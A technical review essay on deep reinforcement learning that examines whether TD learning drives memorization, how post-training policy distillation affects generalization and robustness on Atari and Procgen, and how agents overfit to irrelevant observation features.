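Lyle and colleagues show the same trade-off with kernel methods, which use a fixed rule for how far an update spreads to similar states. They arranged 50 states in a ring with one reward and trained on 40 of them. A kernel that spread updates widely gave better estimates for the other ten states when it learned from full returns, although it blurred the jump in value at the reward. The wide kernel's estimates diverged when it used TD learning with γ = 0.99. A narrow kernel was stable and fitted the training states well, but predicted zero for the other states.

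Early TD targets also contain little that would help a network generalize. Lyle and colleagues used a kernel suited to smooth functions to predict returns over only the next n steps on a randomly generated graph. Training on more states improved predictions for the remaining states when n was large, but not when n was small, because the small-n targets lacked the smooth part of the value function.

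*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) gives another reason why TD learning and interference can conflict. Suppose there are no rewards and γ is 1. If the estimates along a path are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, every target is 1 above its estimate, so a step that raises all the estimates together helps everywhere. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors have the same size but alternate in sign, so a step that moves all the estimates in the same direction makes half of them worse. DQN agents playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man scored much lower when they had both strong interference and errors that often changed sign.

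### How uneven targets may change the network

A kernel is fixed, but a neural network can change how far its updates spread. Lyle and colleagues use an argument about the size of the learning steps to explain why TD learning might reduce that spread. Gradient descent with step size α does not quite follow the slope of its loss L. To a close approximation, it behaves like continuous descent on

L(θ) + (α/4) ‖∇L(θ)‖²,

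where θ stands for the network's parameters. The second term is small where the loss is flat, so training favours solutions that a noisy step would not disturb much.

TD learning has a similar penalty, plus a correction because each step also moves the targets. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, explains that this correction partly offsets the penalty along smooth components. The thesis also reverses the penalty's sign in the published formula so that the term acts as a penalty. Early TD targets vary sharply from one state to the next. Keeping states separate helps a network fit these targets while staying in a flat region, because a noisy step on one state then does not spoil the predictions for its neighbours.

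This makes the effect plausible but doesn't prove it. The penalty also acts in supervised learning, so the argument depends on the claim that TD targets are unusually uneven. Lyle acknowledges that the penalty's effect on interference is hard to derive exactly. A small experiment shows that early targets can have lasting effects: networks interpolated badly between their training states when they had learned rapidly oscillating functions before learning a value function.

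### Measuring interference with the update rank

To measure interference in deep RL agents, Lyle and colleagues sample states from an agent's stored experience. They take one training step on state xᵢ, record how the prediction for every sampled state xⱼ changes, and repeat this for each i from the same starting parameters. The results form a matrix:

Aᵢⱼ = (prediction for xⱼ after a step on xᵢ) − (prediction for xⱼ before it)

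Training a table on one state changes only that state's prediction, so its matrix is diagonal and has full rank. If a single parameter controls every prediction, all rows are proportional and the rank is 1. With two rooms of two states each, the rank would be 2 if training on a state changed both predictions in its room equally and none in the other room.

In practice, tiny effects give almost every matrix full rank, so Lyle and colleagues count only the singular values that exceed 10 per cent of the largest one. Singular values measure the strength of the matrix's independent patterns. This count is the update rank, and a high update rank means that the network learns states separately. For DQN, the prediction is the highest Q-value in each state, and for a policy network, each matrix entry is the size of the change in its action probabilities.

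The update rank of DQN agents on Atari games with frequent rewards started low but had risen significantly after 5 million frames, and their update matrices had begun to resemble those of lookup tables. Agents trained without reward kept a low rank, as the theory predicts, because the value is zero in every state and there are no differences to fit. C51, an agent that predicts the distribution of returns, behaved much like DQN.

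These results do not isolate TD learning as the cause. Without rewards, no value-learning method gives an agent a training signal for distinguishing states. A student network's rank also rose during distillation by regression on a finished agent's values, although it started well below the teacher's.

Experiments on Procgen compare value learning with policy learning more directly. Lyle and colleagues trained agents with PPO and with DAAC, which gives the actor and critic separate networks. DAAC's critic had the highest update rank early in training in every game, and often throughout. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, DAAC's actor had a much lower rank early on than the shared PPO network. Later in training, the actors' rank sometimes exceeded the critic's.

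Lyle and colleagues describe DAAC's critic as receiving only TD gradients. However, Raileanu and Fergus's *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced DAAC, defines the critic's target as the total discounted reward in the rest of the episode. This is regression on full returns, which, according to the eigenvector analysis, does not favor uneven components. If the experiment used this target, something else about predicting values must explain the critic's high rank. DAAC's policy network is also trained to predict each action's advantage, so its low rank does not reflect policy-gradient learning alone.

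### Does the problem come from TD targets or from values?

Bengio and colleagues provide better evidence that TD targets matter, because they changed the target while keeping the data the same. They trained networks on recorded play from expert agents in three Atari games, either by regression on the expert's final Q-values or by TD. After each update, they checked whether the error had also fallen for states shortly before and after the one used in the update. It generally fell in both conditions, but the improvement was more than ten times smaller for most TD learners, and with some optimizers the error rose slightly.

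They also varied λ in TD(λ), where it is a setting of the learning rule, not an eigenvalue. At λ = 0, the agent uses the one-step TD target, and at λ = 1 it uses the full return. As λ increased, the gradients for nearby states in Ms. Pac-Man became more similar. This fits the claim that bootstrapping, or learning from the network's own estimates, makes the network learn states separately.

The link to the generalization gap is weaker. Bengio and colleagues built a task in which an agent sees an 8 × 8 window of an image, moves the window to reveal more, and tries to classify the image within 20 steps. This let them compare RL agents with ordinary classifiers on the same images. They measured interference as the inner product of two states' gradients, which is positive when a gradient step on one state moves the other's prediction in the same direction. Given enough training images, value-based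 agents with less interference tended to have larger generalization gaps, while classifiers with less interference had smaller ones.

Across all training-set sizes, however, the correlation for value-based agents was too weak to show a clear trend. Networks trained by ordinary regression also resembled the TD agents more than the classifiers, so part of the effect may come from predicting numbers. The number of training images explained most of the variation in the gap.

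Results also depend on how researchers define interference. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the change in squared TD errors after an update, which directly measures harm to other predictions. In that paper, training a network to align its gradients reduced interference less effectively than methods that lowered this measure. Update rank differs from both gradient alignment and the change in TD errors because it measures how many independent ways the predictions change, not whether the changes are correct.

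Raileanu and Fergus propose that learning to predict values can lead a network to memorize levels even without bootstrapping. In their example, two levels of the Procgen game Ninja open with scenes that call for the same action, moving right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, and the only reward is 10 at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the first opening would be worth 7.9 and the second 6.1. To predict both values correctly, a network has to recognize the level, for instance by its background. The policy doesn't need this information but can come to rely on it when it shares a network with the value function.

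DAAC, which keeps value gradients out of the policy network, scored 62 per cent higher than PPO on held-out levels. When Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO on more levels, both its held-out score and its value error rose. This would make sense if PPO's value estimates on a small training set are accurate partly because the network has memorized the levels.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much information a network's features contain about which training level the agent is in. On Procgen, a separate PPO critic carried 35 per cent more of this information than a shared network, and a separate actor carried 20 per cent less. They also prove that

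generalization gap ≤ √(2D² · I / n),

where I is the level information in the actor's features, n is the number of training levels, and values lie between −D/2 and D/2. With 200 levels and values between −5 and 5, an I of 0.5 limits the gap to 0.71.

Value information can also help the actor. Phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO, periodically trains the actor's features to predict values, and it improved performance on held-out levels. Garcin and colleagues found that this worked when the value data came from large, varied batches. They attribute the benefit to value information that applies across levels.

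A critic that treats every level separately can even help the policy generalize. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, gave the index of the current training level to the critic but not to the actor. With a separate critic output for each level, the average normalized return on 600 unseen levels per game rose by 40.8 per cent across all 16 Procgen games.

They explain the gain with a simple example. Three actions earn 1, 0.9 and 0.8 in an easy level and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. If the policy chooses them about equally often, a critic that cannot distinguish the levels predicts 0.55 for both. The best action in the hard level then looks worse than expected, and the worst action in the easy level looks better than expected. A critic that predicts 0.9 for the easy level and 0.2 for the hard one removes this error. It has no value estimate for a new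 level, but the agent does not need the critic after training. A DQN agent cannot separate its policy from its value estimates in this way, because it chooses its actions from the Q-values it learns by TD.

Bootstrapping doesn't have to produce memorization either, because a network can learn general features from early TD targets when they contain a pattern it can learn. In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied small networks in a family of artificial environments where the expected TD target is always a quadratic function of the observation. They prove that a single sufficiently informative TD update moves the network's features towards this quadratic pattern. The network can therefore learn useful features for earlier steps that have no reward, even from an inaccurate estimate of later values. The proof relies on the targets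 having this simple form, so it does not rule out memorization in Atari or Procgen.

Level-specific values convincingly explain part of the problem on Procgen, but they cannot explain the Atari results, where agents train on a single game with no separate levels. On Atari, comparisons between training targets on identical data suggest that bootstrapping is the cause. Both mechanisms may operate in a PPO agent, whose critic uses bootstrapped targets and must also predict different values for different levels.

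### From memorization to fragility

A network that memorizes states might also be sensitive to small perturbations. If it treats two similar frames as unrelated, its output may change sharply somewhere between them. But the theorems concern smoothness across transitions from one state to the next, whereas a perturbation changes the pixels of a single observation. Lyle and colleagues expect the two kinds of smoothness to coincide in most settings. They give a doorway between two game levels as an exception, because the frames just before and after it look very different although they are one step apart.

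Adversarial perturbations are a more serious exception. The altered frame usually does not follow from any state, and may never occur in the game, so it has no entry in the transition matrix. A value function can be smooth from each state to the next and still change sharply when an attacker shifts every pixel by one per cent.

The slow part of TD learning may also have little effect on which action the agent takes. Adding 10 to every Q-value changes neither the margin between the best two actions nor the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixels. An agent could therefore badly misjudge the overall level of its Q-values without being easier to attack.

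The update rank describes how predictions respond to a training step, using frames the agent has met, so it does not measure sensitivity to the input either. These frames may differ in hundreds of pixels, so a network could keep them separate and still give almost the same output when any one of them changes slightly. Lyle adds that the rank covers only training observations, and that a network's behaviour on them may not carry over to held-out levels that look different. A direct test would vary how much an agent bootstraps and then measure its robustness to perturbations. Lyle and colleagues instead tested the robustness of distilled networks, which differ from their teachers in more than the absence of TD targets.

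TD learning cannot be the only source of fragility, because image classifiers that learn from fixed labels are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, DQN agents were more susceptible than agents trained with policy-gradient methods, which is compatible with the memorization account. However, DQN also differs from those methods in how it explores and chooses actions, so the comparison does not identify the cause.

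The analysis also assumes a fixed policy, but an agent's policy changes as it improves, and so do the transition matrix, its eigenvectors and the true values. Bengio and colleagues found that updates helped neighbouring states more when a DQN agent was learning to play than when a network learned from recorded expert games. An agent that learns by playing may therefore learn its states less separately than results for a fixed policy and fixed data suggest.

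Even if weak interference makes policies fragile, strengthening it during training could make value estimates diverge, as they did for A and B. Distillation after training can allow strong interference without the feedback that drives this divergence, because the finished teacher's outputs stay fixed while the student learns from them.

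## Distilling a finished policy into a new network

In post-training distillation, the experimenter freezes a trained teacher network, records the states it visits and trains a new student network to reproduce its outputs on those states. Lyle and colleagues expected the student to keep the teacher's skill but treat similar states more alike than the teacher does, which should make it more robust and better at generalizing. They tested robustness on Atari and generalization on Procgen.

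### Three ways to copy a teacher

In the Atari experiment, the teacher was a DQN agent that had trained for 50 million frames, taking a random action 10 per cent of the time. The student received as many updates as an ordinary agent makes over 10 million frames. It drew its examples from a store of up to a million steps, and the frozen teacher kept playing to supply new ones.

The first loss, value distillation, makes the student copy the teacher's Q-values for every action:

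L_value = average over s of Σₐ [Q_S(s, a) − Q_T(s, a)]²,

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. Lyle and colleagues also tried regression on the value of only the action that the teacher took, and the student then played much worse. A likely reason is that the other values go unchecked, so the student may overestimate one of them and choose that action.

In another variant, the student learned advantages, calculated here as each Q-value minus the average over all actions. Subtracting the average removes the overall value of the state, which an agent does not need when choosing between actions. This student played well and had the lowest update rank, so it learned its states less separately than the students in the other variants did.

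The second loss is behaviour cloning with an entropy term:

L_clone = average over (s, a) of [−ln π_S(a|s) − λH(π_S(·|s))],

where a is the action that the teacher took in state s, and H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy. The first part raises the probability of the teacher's action. On its own it would keep pushing that probability towards 1, and the entropy term stops it just short. The paper gives λ as 0.01 in its main text and 0.1 in its appendix. If there are two actions and the teacher always takes the same one, the student's probability for that action levels off at 0.99995 when λ is 0.1, and even closer to 1 when λ is 0.01. The student is therefore almost certain of its action in either case.

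The third loss, which Lyle and colleagues used on Procgen, compares the full action distributions:

L_KL = average over s of [KL(π_S(·|s) ‖ π_T(·|s)) − λH(π_S(·|s))].

The sign in front of λ should be minus, as it is in the cloning loss, but the paper prints a plus. The paper's appendix calls the term an entropy bonus, equal to the one used in training the PPO teacher, and Lyle's thesis uses the same phrase. Training minimizes this loss, so a bonus has to lower it, while a plus sign would reward the student for being certain. The difference is small in practice. If the teacher jumps with probability 0.9 and λ is 0.01, the ideal student jumps with probability 0.898 under the minus sign and 0.902 under the plus sign.

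### Robustness on Atari

Lyle and colleagues compared a value-distilled student, a cloned student and their DQN teacher in four Atari games. They measured each network's return while it played with 1 per cent random actions. They then added Gaussian noise to its observations and checked whether it still chose the same action. A final test blended two observations into one,

o = w·o₁ + (1 − w)·o₂, with w between 0 and 1,

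and checked whether the network's action for the blend matched its action for either original. A network that has learned a separate response to every frame may react to the blend with an action that suits neither.

Both students were more consistent than the teacher under noise and under blending. The cloned student was the most robust. Its return matched or nearly matched the teacher's in three of the four games and was lower in the fourth.

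The student networks were more robust in the experiment, but it does not isolate the cause. They received only a fifth as many updates as the teacher, and shorter training can by itself leave a network smoother. They also learned entirely from a competent player's games, whereas the teacher had learned from its own early mistakes as well. Gaussian noise is a weak test because it almost never points in the direction that harms a policy most, so the results do not show how the students would do against an attacker.

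### Generalization on Procgen

Lyle and colleagues distilled PPO agents on Procgen using only data from the training levels, then tested the students on held-out levels. The students scored significantly higher than their teachers in five games: BigFish, CaveFlyer, Chaser, Climber and BossFight. They gained little or nothing in most of the other games. The researchers report that the students' generalization gap was consistently equal to or smaller than the teachers'.

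Lyle's thesis, published later the same year, reports the same experiment more cautiously, saying that the gap shrank slightly in most games and naming Maze as an exception. Where the teacher had a moderate gap, the student's held-out return rose slowly towards the teacher's level, and slightly exceeded it in BigFish, CaveFlyer, Jumper and StarPilot. In Maze, Miner and Ninja, students needed 90 million steps of data instead of 50 million, because after 50 million they still played worse than their teachers on the training levels.

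In two games, the teacher had almost no gap between training and held-out levels, and the student outperformed it on both. Lyle concludes that memorization had limited PPO's performance even in training. This kind of gain raises the held-out return without shrinking the gap, so anyone who measured only the gap would miss it.

It is unclear how hard the test was, because the paper and the thesis describe the setup differently. The paper describes the teachers as the same agents whose update rank it had measured, and those agents were trained on 10 levels. The thesis refers instead to the hard setting and experimental configuration of Cobbe and colleagues, who normally train on 500 levels.

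The two benefits also come from different agents. The robust students copied DQN agents that had each trained on a single Atari game, while the students that generalized better copied PPO agents on Procgen, using a different loss. Lyle and colleagues did not test whether the BigFish student, for example, was less sensitive to noise than its teacher, or whether the games with the largest gains in robustness also had the largest gains in generalization.

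### A less favourable result

In other Procgen experiments, plain distillation reduced the return on held-out levels. Spigler (2024), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, trained PPO teachers on 200 levels of four games (CoinRun, Jumper, Miner and Ninja) and distilled each into networks of three sizes. The smallest students had about a quarter as many parameters as the teacher, and the largest had three to seven times as many. The table shows the students' scores on held-out levels as a fraction of the teacher's.

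| Student network | Teacher plays, student copies | Student plays, teacher supplies the targets | Student plays, copies and learns from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Same size | 0.84 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| Larger | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.04 |

In the first column, which is closest to the procedure of Lyle and colleagues, a student the same size as its teacher lost 16 per cent of the teacher's score. On 11 Atari games, where training and testing use the same game, a student of that size kept the full score. Students did better when they played the game themselves while learning. A student that has only seen the teacher's games has no examples of how to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes. The last column is Spigler's method, which adds the PPO objective to the distillation loss. Its students matched or slightly exceeded their teachers at the two larger sizes,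 but they also learned from reward, so copying alone does not explain their scores.

None of Spigler's four games is among the five in which Lyle and colleagues found a significant improvement, so the choice of games could account for much of the difference between the two studies' results. Four games are also too few to conclude that distillation generally harms generalization.

Spigler also deliberately damaged some teachers by adding random noise to their parameters, which cut their scores on held-out Procgen levels to 65 per cent of the original. Larger students that copied the damaged teachers reached 63 or 64 per cent, depending on which network played during distillation. A new network therefore does not automatically correct its teacher's mistakes, and it learns them if they appear in the data.

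### The absence of TD gradients, or fixed targets?

Lyle and colleagues give two reasons for the benefit they found. First, the student receives no gradients from TD learning, which encourage memorization. Second, a student that copies only a PPO agent's policy avoids the critic's effect on shared layers, while the teacher can still use value information as it learns to play.

The second reason is that the student's targets stay fixed, whereas a learning agent's targets keep shifting. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Transient Non-stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by periodically distilling the policy into a new network during training.

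An experiment in Lyle's thesis shows that changing targets can make a network worse at learning. Lyle trained small networks to predict a number for each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. After every few thousand steps, Lyle replaced the numbers with new ones and continued from the same parameters. In the smaller networks, the error at the end of each round of training grew as the rounds went by. The largest networks instead benefited from the earlier rounds. A fresh student starts without any such damage. However, the experiment measured how well networks fitted their training images, not how well they generalized to others.

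Ordinary distillation removes both TD gradients and changing targets, so its success cannot show which matters more. In a partial control, Lyle and colleagues trained new networks by TD on the teacher's stored data instead of having them copy its outputs. One used double Q-learning, a variant of DQN's rule, and another used quantile regression, which estimates the distribution of returns. These networks also began with a much lower update rank than the teacher. Starting with a new network is therefore enough to lower the rank at first, with or without TD learning.

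The rank then rose for every method. It tended to be highest for the quantile-regression network, as we would expect if bootstrapping leads networks to learn states separately. But this network also had a harder prediction task than the others, so the comparison only weakly supports the TD explanation.

Spigler's teachers used separate networks for the policy and value functions, so the policy never received gradients from the critic. If distillation helps by removing those gradients, it should not have helped here. The teachers' targets had still shifted throughout training, so if the main benefit comes from fixed targets, the students should have generalized better than the teachers. They generalized worse, which favours the TD explanation, although the small set of games and the students' lack of practice in recovering from mistakes could also have hidden a benefit.

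Weltevrede and colleagues find neither reason fully satisfying, because the theory about TD learning explains the success of distillation only indirectly and the argument from fixed targets lacks a solid theoretical basis.

### A narrower representation

Distillation may also help by making the student rely on fewer parts of the observation. Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with several teachers per student. Their first task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Three numbers describe its state, and the researchers added 27 more to the observation:

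- ten mixtures of the true numbers, with a different recipe in each level
- ten noisy mixtures whose recipe was the same in every level
- three copies of other inputs, chosen afresh for each level
- four inputs of pure noise.

They trained one expert on each of 12 levels and distilled all 12 experts into one student. To see which inputs mattered, they measured how strongly each network's output responded to each input. The experts ignored the pure noise but relied on the level-specific mixtures as well as the true state. The student relied only on the three numbers of the true state. A level-specific mixture that predicts the right action in one level predicts the wrong one in another, so a single student cannot use it for both. More surprisingly, the student also ignored the noisy mixtures, which meant the same thing in every level.

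Guillet and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the best action from each network's last hidden layer. Its accuracy was 91.3 per cent for the experts, 91.6 per cent for a student of two experts and 95.4 per cent for a student of 12, so having two teachers brought almost no improvement. This makes it doubtful that the same mechanism explains the results of Lyle and colleagues, whose students each had one teacher. A PPO teacher trained on many levels has also already been pushed to ignore inputs that mislead it in some of them.

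For image inputs, Guillet and colleagues counted the pixels that noticeably influenced the output. The students depended on fewer pixels than the experts in all eight games, but the reduction varied widely. The count fell from 616 to 84 in the Atari game Carnival and from 148 to 68 in Pong, but only from 1,497 to 1,443 in the Procgen game CoinRun.

This did not reliably lead to generalization. For each Procgen game, the student learned from 50 experts, each trained on a single level. In CoinRun, it solved more than half of 100 new levels, mostly by running right and jumping as soon as possible, but it usually failed when an enemy stood in the way. In BigFish and Jumper, it used fewer pixels than its teachers, but it had not learned what to do in new layouts and almost never succeeded on new levels.

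### A proof about ensembles and varied data

Weltevrede and colleagues proved a limit on how much return a student can lose in new situations. The limit is tighter when several students act together and when their training data cover more of the variation they will meet.

Their main example is Reacher, a robot arm with two joints that has to bring its hand to a target. The shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the target. In training it appears at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and in testing it can appear at any angle. The observation consists of the coordinates of the shoulder, elbow and hand relative to the target. The actions are the turning forces at the two joints. Rotating the whole scene changes all the coordinates but not the forces needed, so the best policy is invariant to rotation. (If the actions were movements up, down, left and right, the correct action would rotate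 with the scene, and the proof would not apply.)

Let G be the set of all rotations and B the set of rotations that relate the training positions to one another. The quantity κ measures how well B covers G:

κ = max over g in G of [min over b in B of ‖g − b‖],

where g and b are rotation matrices. For each possible rotation, one finds the closest rotation in the training set, and κ is the distance in the worst case. If θ is the largest angle between a test position and the nearest training position, κ = 2 sin(θ/2). Four training positions leave a largest angle of 45 degrees, so κ is 0.77. With two positions it is 1.41, and with eight it is 0.39.

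The student in the proof is an ensemble. Each of N networks starts from different random parameters and learns from the same data, and their outputs are averaged to choose the action. The proof has four steps:

1. An infinite ensemble of infinitely wide networks, trained on every rotation in B, is almost invariant to the rotations in G. Its output changes by at most κ times a constant when the scene rotates.
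2. After enough training, this ensemble reproduces the teacher exactly on the training states. Every state that the best policy meets in testing is a rotated version of one of these, so the ensemble's action there is also close to the best action.
3. An ensemble of N networks differs from the infinite one by an amount proportional to 1/√N, with high probability.
4. If the environment responds smoothly to the agent's actions, a small error in the action costs only a small amount of return.

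Together these steps give

J(π*) − J(π_S) ≤ K · (κC₁ + C₂/√N),

where π* is the best policy, π_S is the ensemble, and J is the average return in the test situations. C₁ and C₂ depend on the network design, the data and the states that the best policy visits. C₂ also depends on how the networks start and on the chosen level of confidence. Using 100 students instead of one divides the second term by 10 but leaves the first term unchanged, so a larger ensemble cannot fully make up for missing rotations.

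Weltevrede and colleagues tested both predictions by distilling a hand-written policy that solves the task. The table gives average returns over 20 runs.

| Training positions | κ | Students in the ensemble | Return in training positions | Return in new positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 10 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
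| 4 | 0.77 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |

More positions and more students both helped, but variety in the data helped more. A single student with eight training positions did better than 100 students with four. All five versions performed almost equally well in the training positions, so their training returns did not reveal these differences.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof needs strong assumptions. The networks must be infinitely wide, the policy must output a single number, the teacher must be perfect in every training situation, and the data must contain every training state in all the rotations in B. Step 4 also needs γL_T(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_T limits how far apart two similar situations can be one step later, and L_π limits how quickly the student's action can change with the state. If neighbouring states do not move closer together over time, L_T is at least 1. With γ = 0.99,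 L_π must then be below about 0.01, so the policy can hardly react to the state.

The Reacher teacher does not behave like that. It reverses the force at the shoulder from −2 to 2 after 12 steps, and a good student has to copy this jump. The real networks are also finite and output two numbers. The bound therefore does not guarantee the results in the table, although their agreement with it is encouraging.

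The bound also compares the student with the best policy rather than with its teacher. The teacher may be arbitrarily bad outside the training situations, but the proof does not establish that it is. The proof therefore shows how a student can generalize well, but not why it should generalize better than a teacher trained in the same situations.

In a second version of Reacher, Weltevrede and colleagues also varied the arm's starting pose. Students that learned from four starting situations had an average return of 0.39 in new ones. Adding the same poses at the other three shoulder positions, which completes the set of 90-degree rotations, raised this to 0.48. Adding 12 random poses instead raised it to 0.49. Random poses worked just as well, so the exact symmetry in the proof was unnecessary. Both larger sets had four times as many starting situations as the original, so part of the gain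 may come from having more data.

Their last experiment used Four Rooms, a grid world in which an agent must go through doorways to reach a goal. Rotation plays no special part in this task. The teacher was a PPO agent trained on 200 layouts with Explore-Go, a method in which a separate exploration policy moves the agent to an unusual place at the start of each episode before PPO takes over. The teacher scored 0.92 on its training layouts and 0.74 on 200 new ones.

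Weltevrede and colleagues compared three sets of 500,000 states for training students. The first came from the teacher's ordinary games, the second from games with an exploratory start, and the third was half teacher play and half pure exploration. Students generalized better when trained on either of the more varied sets than on the first, and for every set, ten students together did better than one. Ten students trained on the games with exploratory starts generalized significantly better than the teacher. Collecting their data took about 12 per cent of the environment steps used to train the teacher. The difference in computing time was much smaller, since training a teacher took about two hours and distilling each student about ten minutes, so training ten students in a row took almost as long as training the teacher.

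Unlike distillation, behaviour cloning generalized much worse when trained on the mixed set than on the other two. A distilled student learns what the teacher would do in each state, no matter how the agent got there, whereas a cloned student learns the action the agent actually took. Half of the actions in the mixed set came from a policy that never tried to reach the goal. Cloned students also began to overfit much sooner, and the best settings for cloning went through the data only once or twice, compared with 50 to 100 times for distillation. Varied states are therefore useful only if the teacher can provide good targets for them.

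### What the explanations imply for noise

The TD explanation for better generalization also predicts greater robustness to noise only if smoothness from one state to the next goes along with smoothness between similar images. In that case, it explains why both Atari students were more robust than their teacher. The cloned student was also more robust than the value-distilled one. Neither TD learning nor fixed targets can explain this difference, because both students were trained on fixed targets and without TD learning.

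Lyle had predicted the difference on other grounds. A value function can change abruptly between similar frames, such as those just before and after a point is scored in Pong. A value-distilled student has to reproduce these jumps, while a cloned student has to change its output only where the action changes.

The cloned student's advantage may instead come from how its loss function treats small margins between actions, and have little to do with memorization. If a teacher's two best Q-values are 2.01 and 2.00, value distillation trains the student to reproduce that tiny difference. An error of 0.02 in each value adds only 0.0008 to the loss but can reverse the choice of action. Behaviour cloning keeps pushing the chosen action's score upwards however close the teacher's values were. This could make the action harder to flip, as long as the network's sensitivity to the input does not grow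 at the same rate.

A narrower representation is the most direct reason to expect a more robust student, because noise in a pixel that the network ignores cannot change the action. If each important pixel had the same influence and the margin stayed the same, going from 148 important pixels to 68 in Pong would let the student withstand worst-case changes 2.2 times as large and random noise 1.5 times as strong. But Guillet and colleagues counted pixels relative to the most influential part of each image, so their counts do not measure how strong the influence is. A student that uses half as many pixels but reacts twice as strongly to each one would be no harder to attack and more sensitive to random noise.

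The proof by Weltevrede and colleagues does not predict robustness, because it assumes that the student's actions change smoothly with its observations. Its argument for ensembles may still be relevant. If the students' reactions to a small change differ at random because the students started from different parameters, averaging cancels much of the reaction, but not any part that all the students share. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one policy often harm others trained for the same game. An ensemble may therefore protect better against random noise than against an attacker.

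## Irrelevant features, and agents that distil into each other

A policy that relies on the background can fail on a new level with a different background, or on a familiar level if the image is recoloured. Reliance on irrelevant features is therefore another possible cause of both kinds of failure, besides the memorization that TD learning may encourage. Two agents trained in parallel may be able to correct this reliance in each other if they rely on different irrelevant features.

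### Playing by the clock

Song, Jiang and colleagues named the problem in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Observational overfitting occurs when an agent comes to depend on features of the observation that are irrelevant to the task. Their first example is the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward by moving to the right. They trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the agent highlighted the timer, clouds and background textures. The timer and scenery both change as the character advances, so they indicate how far the agent has got.

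Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, which includes the timer. It still reached a training reward of 5,000, where they stopped training the ordinary agents. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, test scores rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Runs typically varied by about 40, so the gain is probably real, but it is only about 10 per cent.

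The timer is useful only because the agent plays a deterministic game the same way every time, so it is always in the same place after 20 seconds. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this policy confounding, because the agent's behaviour helps create the correlation it relies on. An observation perturbation could do lasting harm to such an agent. If one altered frame causes a badly timed jump, the agent falls behind schedule, and the timer indicates the wrong position even after the image returns to normal.

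*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways that agents can overfit to observations. An over-specific representation contains the features the agent needs along with others it doesn't. An under-specific representation contains only a few features that happened to correlate with success in training. For example, if an agent needs to see obstacles but not a timer, an agent that has extracted both could learn to ignore the timer, whereas one that has extracted only the timer must first learn to see the obstacles.

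### Why training keeps the irrelevant input

To isolate the problem, Song and colleagues built tasks in which the rules and rewards stay the same and only the observation changes between levels. Each observation combines two functions of the state, one shared by all levels and one specific to the level. Any generalization gap must therefore come from the level-specific part.

A one-dimensional example shows why training does not remove a policy's dependence on an irrelevant feature. Suppose the state is a number s and the best action is 2s. The agent observes (s, cs), where c depends on the level and equals 1 in the only training level. The policy multiplies the two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so any weights that sum to 2 are perfect in training. Gradient descent from zero raises both weights equally, because the inputs are identical, and stops at 1 and 1. In a new level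 with c = −1, the action is then s − s = 0 in every state. Weights of 2 and 0 would have worked in both levels, but nothing in training favours them. A second training level with c = −1 would have forced w₂ to zero.

Song and colleagues prove that, for this reason, a one-step linear task must have a generalization gap. The gap persisted in longer linear tasks with 1,000 level-specific inputs and 100 that were the same in every level. It grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

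In the small example, w₂ also determines how strongly the policy reacts when only the second input changes. A policy that relies on an irrelevant feature is therefore fragile to changes in that feature, but not necessarily more fragile to other changes. If both inputs receive independent noise with standard deviation σ, the action's standard deviation is σ√(w₁² + w₂²), which is 1.41σ for weights 1 and 1, and 2σ for weights 2 and 0. The policy with weights 1 and 1 fails on the new level but withstands noise better, because it averages two copies of the same information. A worst-case perturbation that can move each input by ε shifts the action by 2ε for both policies. Removing irrelevant features can thus improve generalization without improving robustness to noise or attacks.

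The network's design also affects how easily it memorizes levels. In another test, Song and colleagues showed networks only the level-specific part of the observation, so that no general rule could work and the networks had to memorize. A network with 600,000 parameters could memorize 30 levels but not 50. One with 622,000 parameters and a different design could memorize 2 but not 5, and a deeper version with 823,000 could not memorize even 2. On CoinRun, the networks that were worse at memorizing generalized better.

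### One task drawn in many ways

In *Representation Convergence*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe changes of appearance with a rendering function f, which turns each state s into an image f(s). The rewards, rules and starting states are the same under every rendering. Training covers only some renderings, and Z is the probability that a randomly drawn rendering is one of these.

They measure a policy's sensitivity to irrelevant features by the largest total variation distance between its actions under two renderings of one state:

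R = max over s, f, f̃ of TV(π(·|f(s)), π(·|f̃(s))).

If the agent at the chasm jumps with probability 0.9 against a brown background and 0.6 against a blue one, R is at least 0.3. A policy with R = 0 has the same action probabilities however the scene is rendered.

Their main result concerns an update from an old policy to a new one. Let J_all be the new policy's average return over all renderings. Then

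J_all ≥ L − C₀D − C₁R_old − C₂R_new − 2 max|r| (1 − Z)/(1 − γ).

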